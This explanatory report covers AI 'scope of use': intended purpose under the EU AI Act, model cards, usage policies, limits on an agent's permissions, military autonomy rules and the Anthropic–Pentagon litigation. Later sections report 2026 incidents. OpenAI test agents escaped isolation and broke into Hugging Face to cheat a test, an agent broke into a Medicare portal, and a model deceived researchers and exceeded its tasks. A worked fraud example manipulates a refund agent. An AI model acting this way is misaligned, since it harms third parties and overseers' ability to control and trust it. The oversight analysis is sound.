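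*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A recruiter with 600 CVs and one afternoon, for example, will be tempted to read only the 50 that the tool ranks highest. The provider may forbid this, but must also plan for it because it is so predictable. Using the tool to choose lottery numbers is also misuse, but the provider could hardly be expected to foresee it. Because foreseeable misuse must be planned for, a provider cannot deal with every awkward use by declaring it out of scope.

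The provider puts most of this into the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must give its intended purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the risks of intended use or foreseeable misuse, the measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs, and any changes the provider planned in advance. These requirements cover most of the eight parts. They cover the people affected less fully, because the provider has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and the same qualification applies to specifications for the input data. The article does not explicitly require a list of excluded uses, although the duty to describe foreseeable misuse is similar.

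The Act's nearest equivalent to a review trigger is a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. UK medical device rules work similarly. According to NHS guidance, the approved body that assesses a device, where there is one, must review any change to its intended purpose, and may have to reassess the documentation if the change alters the balance of risk and benefit. These triggers depend on the manufacturer changing something, so they would not cover the sepsis tool, where the hospital used the same software on different patients. The US Intelligence Community covers this better by asking staff to set an interval for checking whether the training data still represent current conditions, and to decide in advance how much drift they will accept.

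Engineers who build automated vehicles write down the operating conditions separately, as an *operational design domain*. This is the set of conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, such as types of road, speeds, areas, weather and times of day. A motorway system's domain might be divided roads, speeds below 95 km/h, daylight and no snow. The car can check most of these conditions with its sensors, a map and a clock. Such checks are harder for office software, which can detect that a CV is in Polish but can't easily detect whether a recruiter has read it. The domain is narrower than a scope of use, because it covers how and where the car drives but not who may use it or for what.

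In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that accompany trained machine-learning models. A card gives the model's test results for different groups and conditions, along with its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. One of their examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. It suggests uses such as finding the smiling pictures in an album, and rules out detecting emotions because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only how a face looked. Stating the reason helps readers assess uses that the card doesn't mention. A bank, for example, can work out that the model is also unsuitable for judging how enthusiastic an applicant is in a video interview. But a model card does not by itself oblige anyone to stay within the intended uses.

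### Tools with no single task

The MHRA warns against products that bundle unrelated functions. In its example, a manufacturer combines separate predictions of sepsis, cardiac arrest and other risks and sells them as one product for "patient triaging". Each part has a clear purpose, but the evidence has to cover all of them, and no single trial could test the whole product. A general-purpose model is an extreme case. The same chatbot can draft an email, summarise a medical record and rank CVs, and its developer could not list all its uses, let alone test them.

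Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended uses would depend on how the provider presents it. If the provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as intended too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The draft is not binding, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become a benchmark for the authorities that check classification.

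Developers mostly rely on *usage policies*, which set out what customers may not do. The policy that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted in October 2025 bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions "in sensitive areas without human review" (OpenAI, 2025). The thirteen areas include employment, housing, credit, medicine, law enforcement and essential government services. By June 2026 OpenAI had replaced "decisions" with "actions", which also covers transactions and submissions. The change makes sense for *AI agents*, systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, because an agent can submit a form without deciding anything in the usual sense. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers OpenAI's own agent, prohibits automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement", a standard that sounds lower than review.

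OpenAI's policy also bars tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* reports. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in the Pentagon's principles. The law firm adds that Anthropic announced similar revisions in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as one way for developers to shift liability to users.

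The main objection to treating a usage policy as a scope is that nobody can test a model against it. The rule on human review specifies no task, population or level of accuracy. An auditor could check whether a person reviewed each rejected application, but that would not show whether the model ranks applications well. The policy forbids some uses but contains no claim that the model is fit for the rest. Developers could fairly reply that a policy for millions of customers cannot specify the base rate on a particular hospital ward, and that the customer knows it. This is a good reason for the developer not to write the full scope, but the customer then has to write it.

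Some organisations approve each use of a general-purpose model separately. The bank could write its eight-part scope for a CV tool built on such a model as it would for any other tool, but getting the evidence is difficult. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through such a case with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their example, software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and compares these lists to score each applicant. It then ranks the applicants into a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final decision. A company that builds this system on another firm's model is responsible for making the whole system comply with the AI Act, but may be unable to get the technical information needed to prove compliance. Their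 argument rests on legal analysis and a simplified example, so it shows where gaps could arise, not how often they do.

The bank can fill part of the gap by testing the finished tool on its own past applications, but it won't know when the developer has changed the underlying model unless the contract requires notice. The US Intelligence Community asks its staff two questions that would help here: what is the minimum they need to know before approving an AI, and what limits follow if an outside supplier claims that its methods are proprietary?

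A company also has to communicate an internal approval to the people who use the software. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but a customer's employee screens CVs with it anyway. The customer might then take on the duties of a high-risk provider without anyone in charge knowing.

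AI agents raise a further problem. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes people can draw meaningful boundaries around a system when they deploy it, and that its risks will then stay fairly stable. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and once offered to deliver products in person. Results in the company's offices improved greatly with better models and oversight tools. But when the same system was then used at the Wall Street Journal's offices in late 2025, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

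The written task was much the same in both offices, but the customers were different, so the good results from Anthropic's offices were a poor guide to what would happen at the newspaper. This supports Gardhouse and colleagues on one point, since a scope of only "run the vending machine" would have settled almost nothing. But a scope could also have set a minimum price for each product, a spending limit and a list of permitted suppliers, which would have ruled out most of the losses. For an agent, the list of permitted actions has to set many of the limits that a description of the task sets for a simpler tool. That list will be harder to write for an agent with access to someone's email and bank account, where a series of steps that each look harmless can lead to a harmful result.

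### What a narrow scope gives up

Every exclusion rules out some beneficial uses. While the manufacturer in the gall bladder example spends two years on its new study, general practitioners cannot use the software, and patients under 45 have to wait for another study. Some of them might have been diagnosed earlier. The loss could be larger with general-purpose models, because much of their value comes from uses that nobody thought to list. If employees need a signed eight-part scope before asking a chatbot to shorten an email, they will either give up on the chatbot or use it without permission.

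A narrow scope may make people less safe. In February 2026 the UK regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on medical products built on language models. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, which are not the agency's policy. They thought disclaimers were insufficient and wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits, such as disabling diagnostic outputs in tools not meant for clinical use. They also recognised that users might lose interest in a product with strong limits and turn to a general-purpose chatbot without them. A patient who wants her blood test explained would then get an answer from a tool that nobody has tested for the purpose. The participants recommended that unregulated chatbots stop giving medical advice. This would remove the unrestricted alternative, but it would also take advice away from people who have no other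 quick way to get it.

The MHRA's guidance suggests the more modest solution of starting with a specific purpose and adding to it as evidence comes in. How much a narrow scope limits an organisation then depends largely on how long it takes to widen. The bank loses little by excluding apprenticeship applications at first if it can test its CV tool on them in two weeks, but if approval takes two years, it will be under strong pressure to write a broad and vague scope at the start. It also makes sense to save the full eight parts for uses where a mistake could leave someone without a job or a home, or harm their health, and to let staff shorten emails under a general rule.

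## How a scope of use is enforced, and what follows when a system leaves it

Even a well-written scope can fail once people start using the tool. Staff may use it for something nobody approved, as the benefits office did when it ran its housing tool on disability claims. An AI agent may also do something staff never allowed, even when they use it exactly as planned. An organisation can train, warn or discipline employees who ignore a scope, but it can't do this with an agent, so it has to rely on how the developer trained the agent and on what the surrounding software lets it do.

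### How a tool drifts into new uses

Unapproved uses often build up gradually. A well-documented example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The American news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that the program's creator, Tim Brennan, had designed it for corrections departments, which decide on treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing. He had at first wanted to stay away from the courts. But in Wisconsin, judges also saw the scores in the reports they read before sentencing.

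Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, agreed to a plea deal of a year in the county jail. After seeing his scores, the judge rejected the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. Brennan later testified that he had not designed the program for use in sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

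Brennan told the court that he had gradually softened on judges' use of COMPAS. Judges were already using it when the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *Loomis* that they could consider the scores within limits. The ruling required a written warning that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

Nobody had to make a large decision for judges to start using the score, because it was already in the file. But a wrong score does more harm in sentencing. An offender with a mistakenly high score might have to attend a course he doesn't need if a corrections department relies on it, but might spend extra months in prison if a judge does.

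### What the AI Act requires

Article 26(1) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use. A written policy is therefore not enough if the deployer does nothing to make staff follow it. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system become high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

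Suppose a shipping company pays for a general chatbot whose provider clearly forbids customers from using it for hiring. The company may still have it suggest wording for a job advertisement, because that doesn't evaluate anyone. Then a recruiter with 200 applications sets up a standard prompt that scores each CV out of ten, and the hiring team starts using the scores to make shortlists. The Act lists evaluating job candidates as a high-risk use. It exempts some minor preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and scoring applicants from their personal histories would almost certainly count as profiling.

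The shipping company would then be the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It would have to assess the risks, test the system's accuracy, write technical documentation, design human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, the Act's procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. It would also have a deployer's duties, because its own recruiters use the system.

The company would struggle to do all this without information from the chatbot's developer. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and give it the necessary information and technical access. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Because the developer forbade this use, the shipping company has no right under this article to demand the documents it needs. This seems fair to the developer,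 and it gives the company a strong reason to buy a tool built for hiring.

The rule is less convincing when management doesn't know about the prompt. It is unclear whether one recruiter's use on one afternoon would count as the company changing the system's purpose. The company would find it much harder to disown a regular practice across the hiring team. It could reduce the risk by blocking bulk uploads of CVs, but recruiters will probably look for a workaround unless they also get an approved tool.

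Article 25 also fits the benefits office poorly. Its fraud tool was most likely high-risk from the start, so moving it from housing to disability claims did not make it high-risk. The office probably wouldn't become the provider through a substantial modification either, because it changed only the claims it fed into the tool. It would, however, breach Article 26 if the instructions limited the tool to housing claims.

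These articles may not apply to an AI agent. Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, they are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, so the shop has to decide for itself how tightly to limit the agent.

### How the limits on an agent work

A shop that uses ordinary software to look up orders mainly has to control who sees which data. An agent that can also send money needs further limits. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They call the rules on data "access control" and the rest "action control", which has to operate at the moment the agent acts. The terms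 are their own, but the distinction is useful because permission to read an order should not include permission to refund it.

The basic principle is to give the agent only the access it needs for its task. The refund agent gets its own login, which opens order and delivery records but not payroll. The shop then lists the tools the agent may use and the destinations it may contact, and blocks everything else. A list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can list every destination an agent should avoid.

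Spending caps limit the damage from mistakes the shop did not anticipate. Human approval makes most sense before steps that are hard to reverse, provided the person reads the request first. A time limit ends a task that has gone on too long and cancels the login the agent used for it. The stop function should cut off the agent's access from outside, since an agent that has gone wrong may not respond properly to an instruction to stop.

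The table shows how the shop might combine these limits. The amounts are invented.

| Activity | The agent may do alone | A person must approve | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Orders and deliveries of the customer who wrote in | Earlier complaints by the same customer | Other customers' records; staff files |
| Refunds | Up to €50, once per order, to the original payment method | Between €50 and €500, or a second refund on the same order | Over €500; any payment to a new card or account |
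| Orders | Cancel an order that has not left the warehouse | Send a replacement | Delete an order record |
| Messages | Reply to the customer's address on file | Offer compensation beyond the refund | Write to anyone else |
| Total spending | Up to €2,000 a day | Up to €4,000 on a busy day | Anything above €4,000 |
| Time | Ten minutes per case, then hand over to staff | One extension of ten minutes | Carry on in the background |
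| Its own permissions | None | None | Raise a cap, create a login or start another agent |

Requests in the "barred" column go to a member of staff, who handles them without the agent.

Suppose a fraudster finds wording that reliably gets the agent to refund €49. If the only limit were €50 per refund, he could place 1,000 requests overnight and collect €49,000. The daily cap stops the agent after 40 refunds, or €1,960. If nobody looks at the accounts during a three-day holiday weekend, the shop loses €5,880. The shop's largest likely loss therefore depends on both the daily cap and how often someone checks the accounts.

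The fraudster's message is what security specialists call an untrusted input. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, says a poorly designed AI system can open new routes for attackers, for example through reliance on such inputs, excessive access, or automated actions without adequate safeguards. A customer-service agent can hardly avoid untrusted inputs, since its job is to read messages from strangers, but the shop has more control over what the agent can access and do.

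Where the shop puts these limits matters as much as what they are. It could write "never refund more than €50 without approval" in the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to comply. Or it could program the payment system to reject any larger refund from the agent's login unless a person has approved it. In the second case, a customer who persuades the agent that she deserves €400 still can't get that refund until a member of staff approves it.

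Someone also has to be responsible for the table and decide when to change it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises government agencies and large companies to make a named executive accountable for the risks from the organisation's own use of AI.

### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with their usual safeguards reduced. The main remaining limit was that the agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they did. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four private collections of code. According to WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had been looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

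Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and suspected an AI agent, but did not know whose it was. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible, published a technical report in August, and promised stricter network restrictions, better isolation and more monitoring.

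Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters that talk of an AI acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company, because switching off safeguards "is a human decision". He is right that the people who made that decision should answer for it. But the agents got past isolation that OpenAI had not chosen to switch off, and a company could fail to foresee that even after thinking carefully about which safeguards to remove.

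An earlier incident, which came to light later, took place on 19 June, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI has said that the model had difficulty finding the information and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", as quoted by Edison in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*.

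No one in the Australian government noticed the incident. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded it internally by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament, reports that on 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

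OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, but Edison lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much earlier, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. Kwon also said he did not believe staff had used AI to write the notification email. It later emerged that they had used it for parts of the text, although people had reviewed and sent the message.

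That was an explanation, but accountability also requires someone who can impose consequences, and there was little sign of that here. The federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same account, from a news aggregator, describes the breach as breaking no current law. The lack of a formal report to police doesn't establish that, and no court has considered the question.

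On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review is worded more cautiously, recommending that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Until a law takes effect, a company whose agent breaks into a government website can largely decide for itself whether to tell anyone. OpenAI and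 Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a reporting law.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because of results from its own tests. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model did not reliably follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Researchers had set the scope and authorisation for these test tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Because OpenAI's staff found the problem before release, the delay affected the company and customers never used the model.

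OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mostly describes improvements in professional work, such as better slides and spreadsheets, and gives no figure for how often the model now exceeds its authority. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access.

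### Whether a written limit is enough

OpenAI resumed training without internet access, which suggests that it no longer thought instructions and training were enough. Even an agent that breaks its written limits in one run out of ten million would break them about 100 times in a billion runs. A company operating at that scale needs a barrier that works when the agent ignores its instructions.

Suppose such a barrier stops 99 out of 100 attempts. The 100 breaches then fall to one, but only if the agents that try to get out are no better than others at finding gaps in it. That assumption is doubtful for agents skilled at hacking. At Hugging Face, the agents that ignored the limit were also able to defeat the isolation. Access rights are much stronger than written instructions, but they are software and can have faults.

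The Medicare case shows a different weakness, which is that a list of permitted websites does not control what an agent does on them. If OpenAI had given its research agent such a list, the Medicare statistics portal might well have been on it, since it publishes data on medical spending. The agent would then have been allowed to visit the site but not to break into it. To prevent a break-in, the system would also have had to check what the agent was sending to the site. The portal's own security failed too, since it should have kept the agent out of non-public files.

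Some parts of a scope are very hard to enforce through access rights. The payment system can reject a €400 refund, but it can't check whether the agent approved a €40 refund to the original card because the item was faulty or because it believed an invented story. Staff need a record of the agent's reasons to find a refund of the second kind, and the written rule to recognise it as a mistake. Without a stated scope, OpenAI's reviewers would also have had no clear basis for distinguishing breaches from ordinary research among billions of runs.

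Written limits alone are a poor way to constrain an agent whose mistakes could be serious. They may be enough for an agent that can only suggest text for someone to edit, because its permissions already prevent most harm. If an agent can spend money or contact outside systems, the important limits should be built into the payment system, the network and the login, and the written scope should cover what these can't check.

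### What tight limits cost

The refund shop could make its agent safer by lowering the amount it may refund alone from €50 to €10. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a week, of which 100 are for up to €10, 600 are for between €10 and €50, 280 are for between €50 and €500, and 20 are for more. If each approval takes staff four minutes, they spend about 19 hours a week approving 280 requests at the €50 limit, and about 59 hours approving 880 at the €10 limit.

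If the agent wrongly pays 2% of the 600 additional requests, at an average of €30, the shop loses €360 a week. Forty extra hours of staff time at €20 an hour cost €800. The lower limit therefore costs more than it saves, even if staff catch every mistake. It also makes customers wait longer for small refunds. The daily cap is a cheaper protection against a large fraud because it rarely affects ordinary customers.

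It would make sense to require approval for an agent that could delete a hospital's records or transfer a company's savings, even if the agent were almost always right. One mistake might do more harm than losing years of staff time.

Tight limits reduce the value of what developers are trying to sell. According to Gangwar, people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be especially good at handling tasks without human help. A customer who has to approve every step gets little benefit from that ability. Training without internet access probably also makes it harder for a model to practise online research, one of the tasks customers want agents to do.

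An organisation can start with tight limits and relax them where its records justify it. If staff have approved nearly all refunds between €50 and €100 for three months, and a separate check of a random sample finds few mistakes, the shop has good reason to let the agent pay refunds in that range without approval. The separate check is necessary because a high approval rate may only mean that staff have stopped reading the requests.

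## Human judgement over force, and who may limit a military AI system

When armed forces use an AI model built by a private company, both the company and the government may want to set limits on its use. In 2026, a disagreement over who sets those limits put Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in court against the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The department already had its own rules on what a weapon may do without human involvement.

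### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the department kept this wording when it revised the directive that year.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general category, such as "any tank of this model". An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons have a person *on the loop*, who watches and can stop an attack.

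The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a note for members of Congress, explains that under the directive a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search 20 square kilometres for two hours and destroy mobile missile launchers. She has checked that the area is free of civilians. The drone finds a vehicle and fires, and nobody has to look at the vehicle first. If it was a lorry carrying water pipes, people may find out only afterwards. Unlike a benefits caseworker, who judges one claim at a time, the commander judges the whole mission in advance. Her judgement is therefore only as good as her information about how often the drone mistakes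 lorries for launchers, which is why much of the directive concerns testing and training. The drone must also keep to the time and area she intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. They check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of the risk to anyone who is not a target. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials check the results of realistic tests, the operators' training and the plans for monitoring. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires both approvals again,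 much as the bank's scope for its CV tool required a new test for a new type of job.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines or AI that is not part of a weapon. It may therefore not cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence for the officer who chooses the targets, even if the chatbot's mistakes lead to a strike on the wrong building.

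Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not resolving ambiguities in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again did not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment". That criticism is fair, but the directive improves on the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles by naming the officials who must decide whether the level of human judgment is appropriate for a particular weapon. Those officials could still set the level too low, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons.

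### Whether the January 2026 memo changed the rule

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a department-wide AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". A reader might reasonably suspect that the requirement for human judgement no longer applied.

The memo's text does not support that, because it does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgement over force, and it does not repeal or amend anything by name. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the directive as the department's policy. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The research service explained this duty but mentioned no such notice. The directive's requirement for human judgement was therefore very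 probably still in force that spring.

The memo may nevertheless have made the rule easier to avoid. It set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Congress has never put the directive's requirements into statute. The directive's own waiver covers only the senior review, so a weapon that skips the review must still allow for human judgement. As written, the board's authority has no such limit. It is unclear whether Hegseth meant that authority to cover weapons approvals, although the memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles.

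Congress might not hear about such a waiver promptly, since a waiver for one weapon is arguably not a change to the directive. In that case, Congress would have to rely on the annual report on lethal autonomous weapons that the Secretary must submit until the end of 2029. The memo also requires the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memo. That could affect the responsible-AI strategy, which the directive applies to weapons that contain AI.

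### How closely projects follow the guidelines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of military AI projects on 14 October 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the public broadcaster NPR carried by KJZZ, reports the results. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool, on six "tenets" for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo.

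Most of them had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in real operations, though this figure is hard to interpret because some teams may have looked for risks more carefully than others.

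The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define the responsibilities of its AI oversight office more clearly. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets are guidance, so a project can depart from them without breaking a rule. But Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for the weapons it covers, so an official on such a project who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the weapon is a more serious concern than one who hasn't read the tenets.

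These few overseers will likely have more work. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. It is supposed to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Two excluded uses

The Pentagon began using special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, in March 2025. That July it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

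In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract terms with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. Meanwhile, Hegseth's January memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

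On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and told the company to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

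Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". Anthropic received official notice of the designation the same day. It filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

In the first rulings, the California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the supply of military AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work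 but could continue working for other agencies.

### Why the courts reached different results

Both statutes let the government exclude a supplier whose products present a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
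| Court | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The California case was fairly easy to decide on the wording. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He had warned of "backdoors", but by the time of the ruling neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining difference was that the government did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press.

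The judge also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a proper hearing before acting. She thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat, and officials were still discussing cooperation with it months later.

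Judge Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. According to the National Law Review, they held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. They accepted that the California court could reasonably find no bad motive, but they read the broader statute as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only similar conduct. Similarly, a school that forbids "hitting, kicking or otherwise touching" another pupil probably doesn't mean to forbid handshakes. The majority replied that the definition uses "manipulate" twice and that the word doesn't always imply bad intent.

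The dissent seems more persuasive. Replacing "an adversary" with "any person" widens the group of suppliers who might present a risk, but it doesn't follow that the statute covers conduct with no harmful intent. The majority's reading is also surprisingly broad. The National Law Review points out that a software company could qualify as a risk because it can push updates, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. On the other hand, Congress chose different words in the two statutes, and judges usually assume that it had a reason.

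The courts also disagreed about the Constitution on essentially the same record, so the wording does not fully explain their different conclusions. The D.C. majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating through years of the company's public advocacy. Judge Lin saw the Pentagon's action as punishment for criticism. The majority also thought a hearing after the decision was enough, and it treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's notice procedure as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

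Both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts and from contractors' work on those contracts, while the injunction against the broader measures remains in place.

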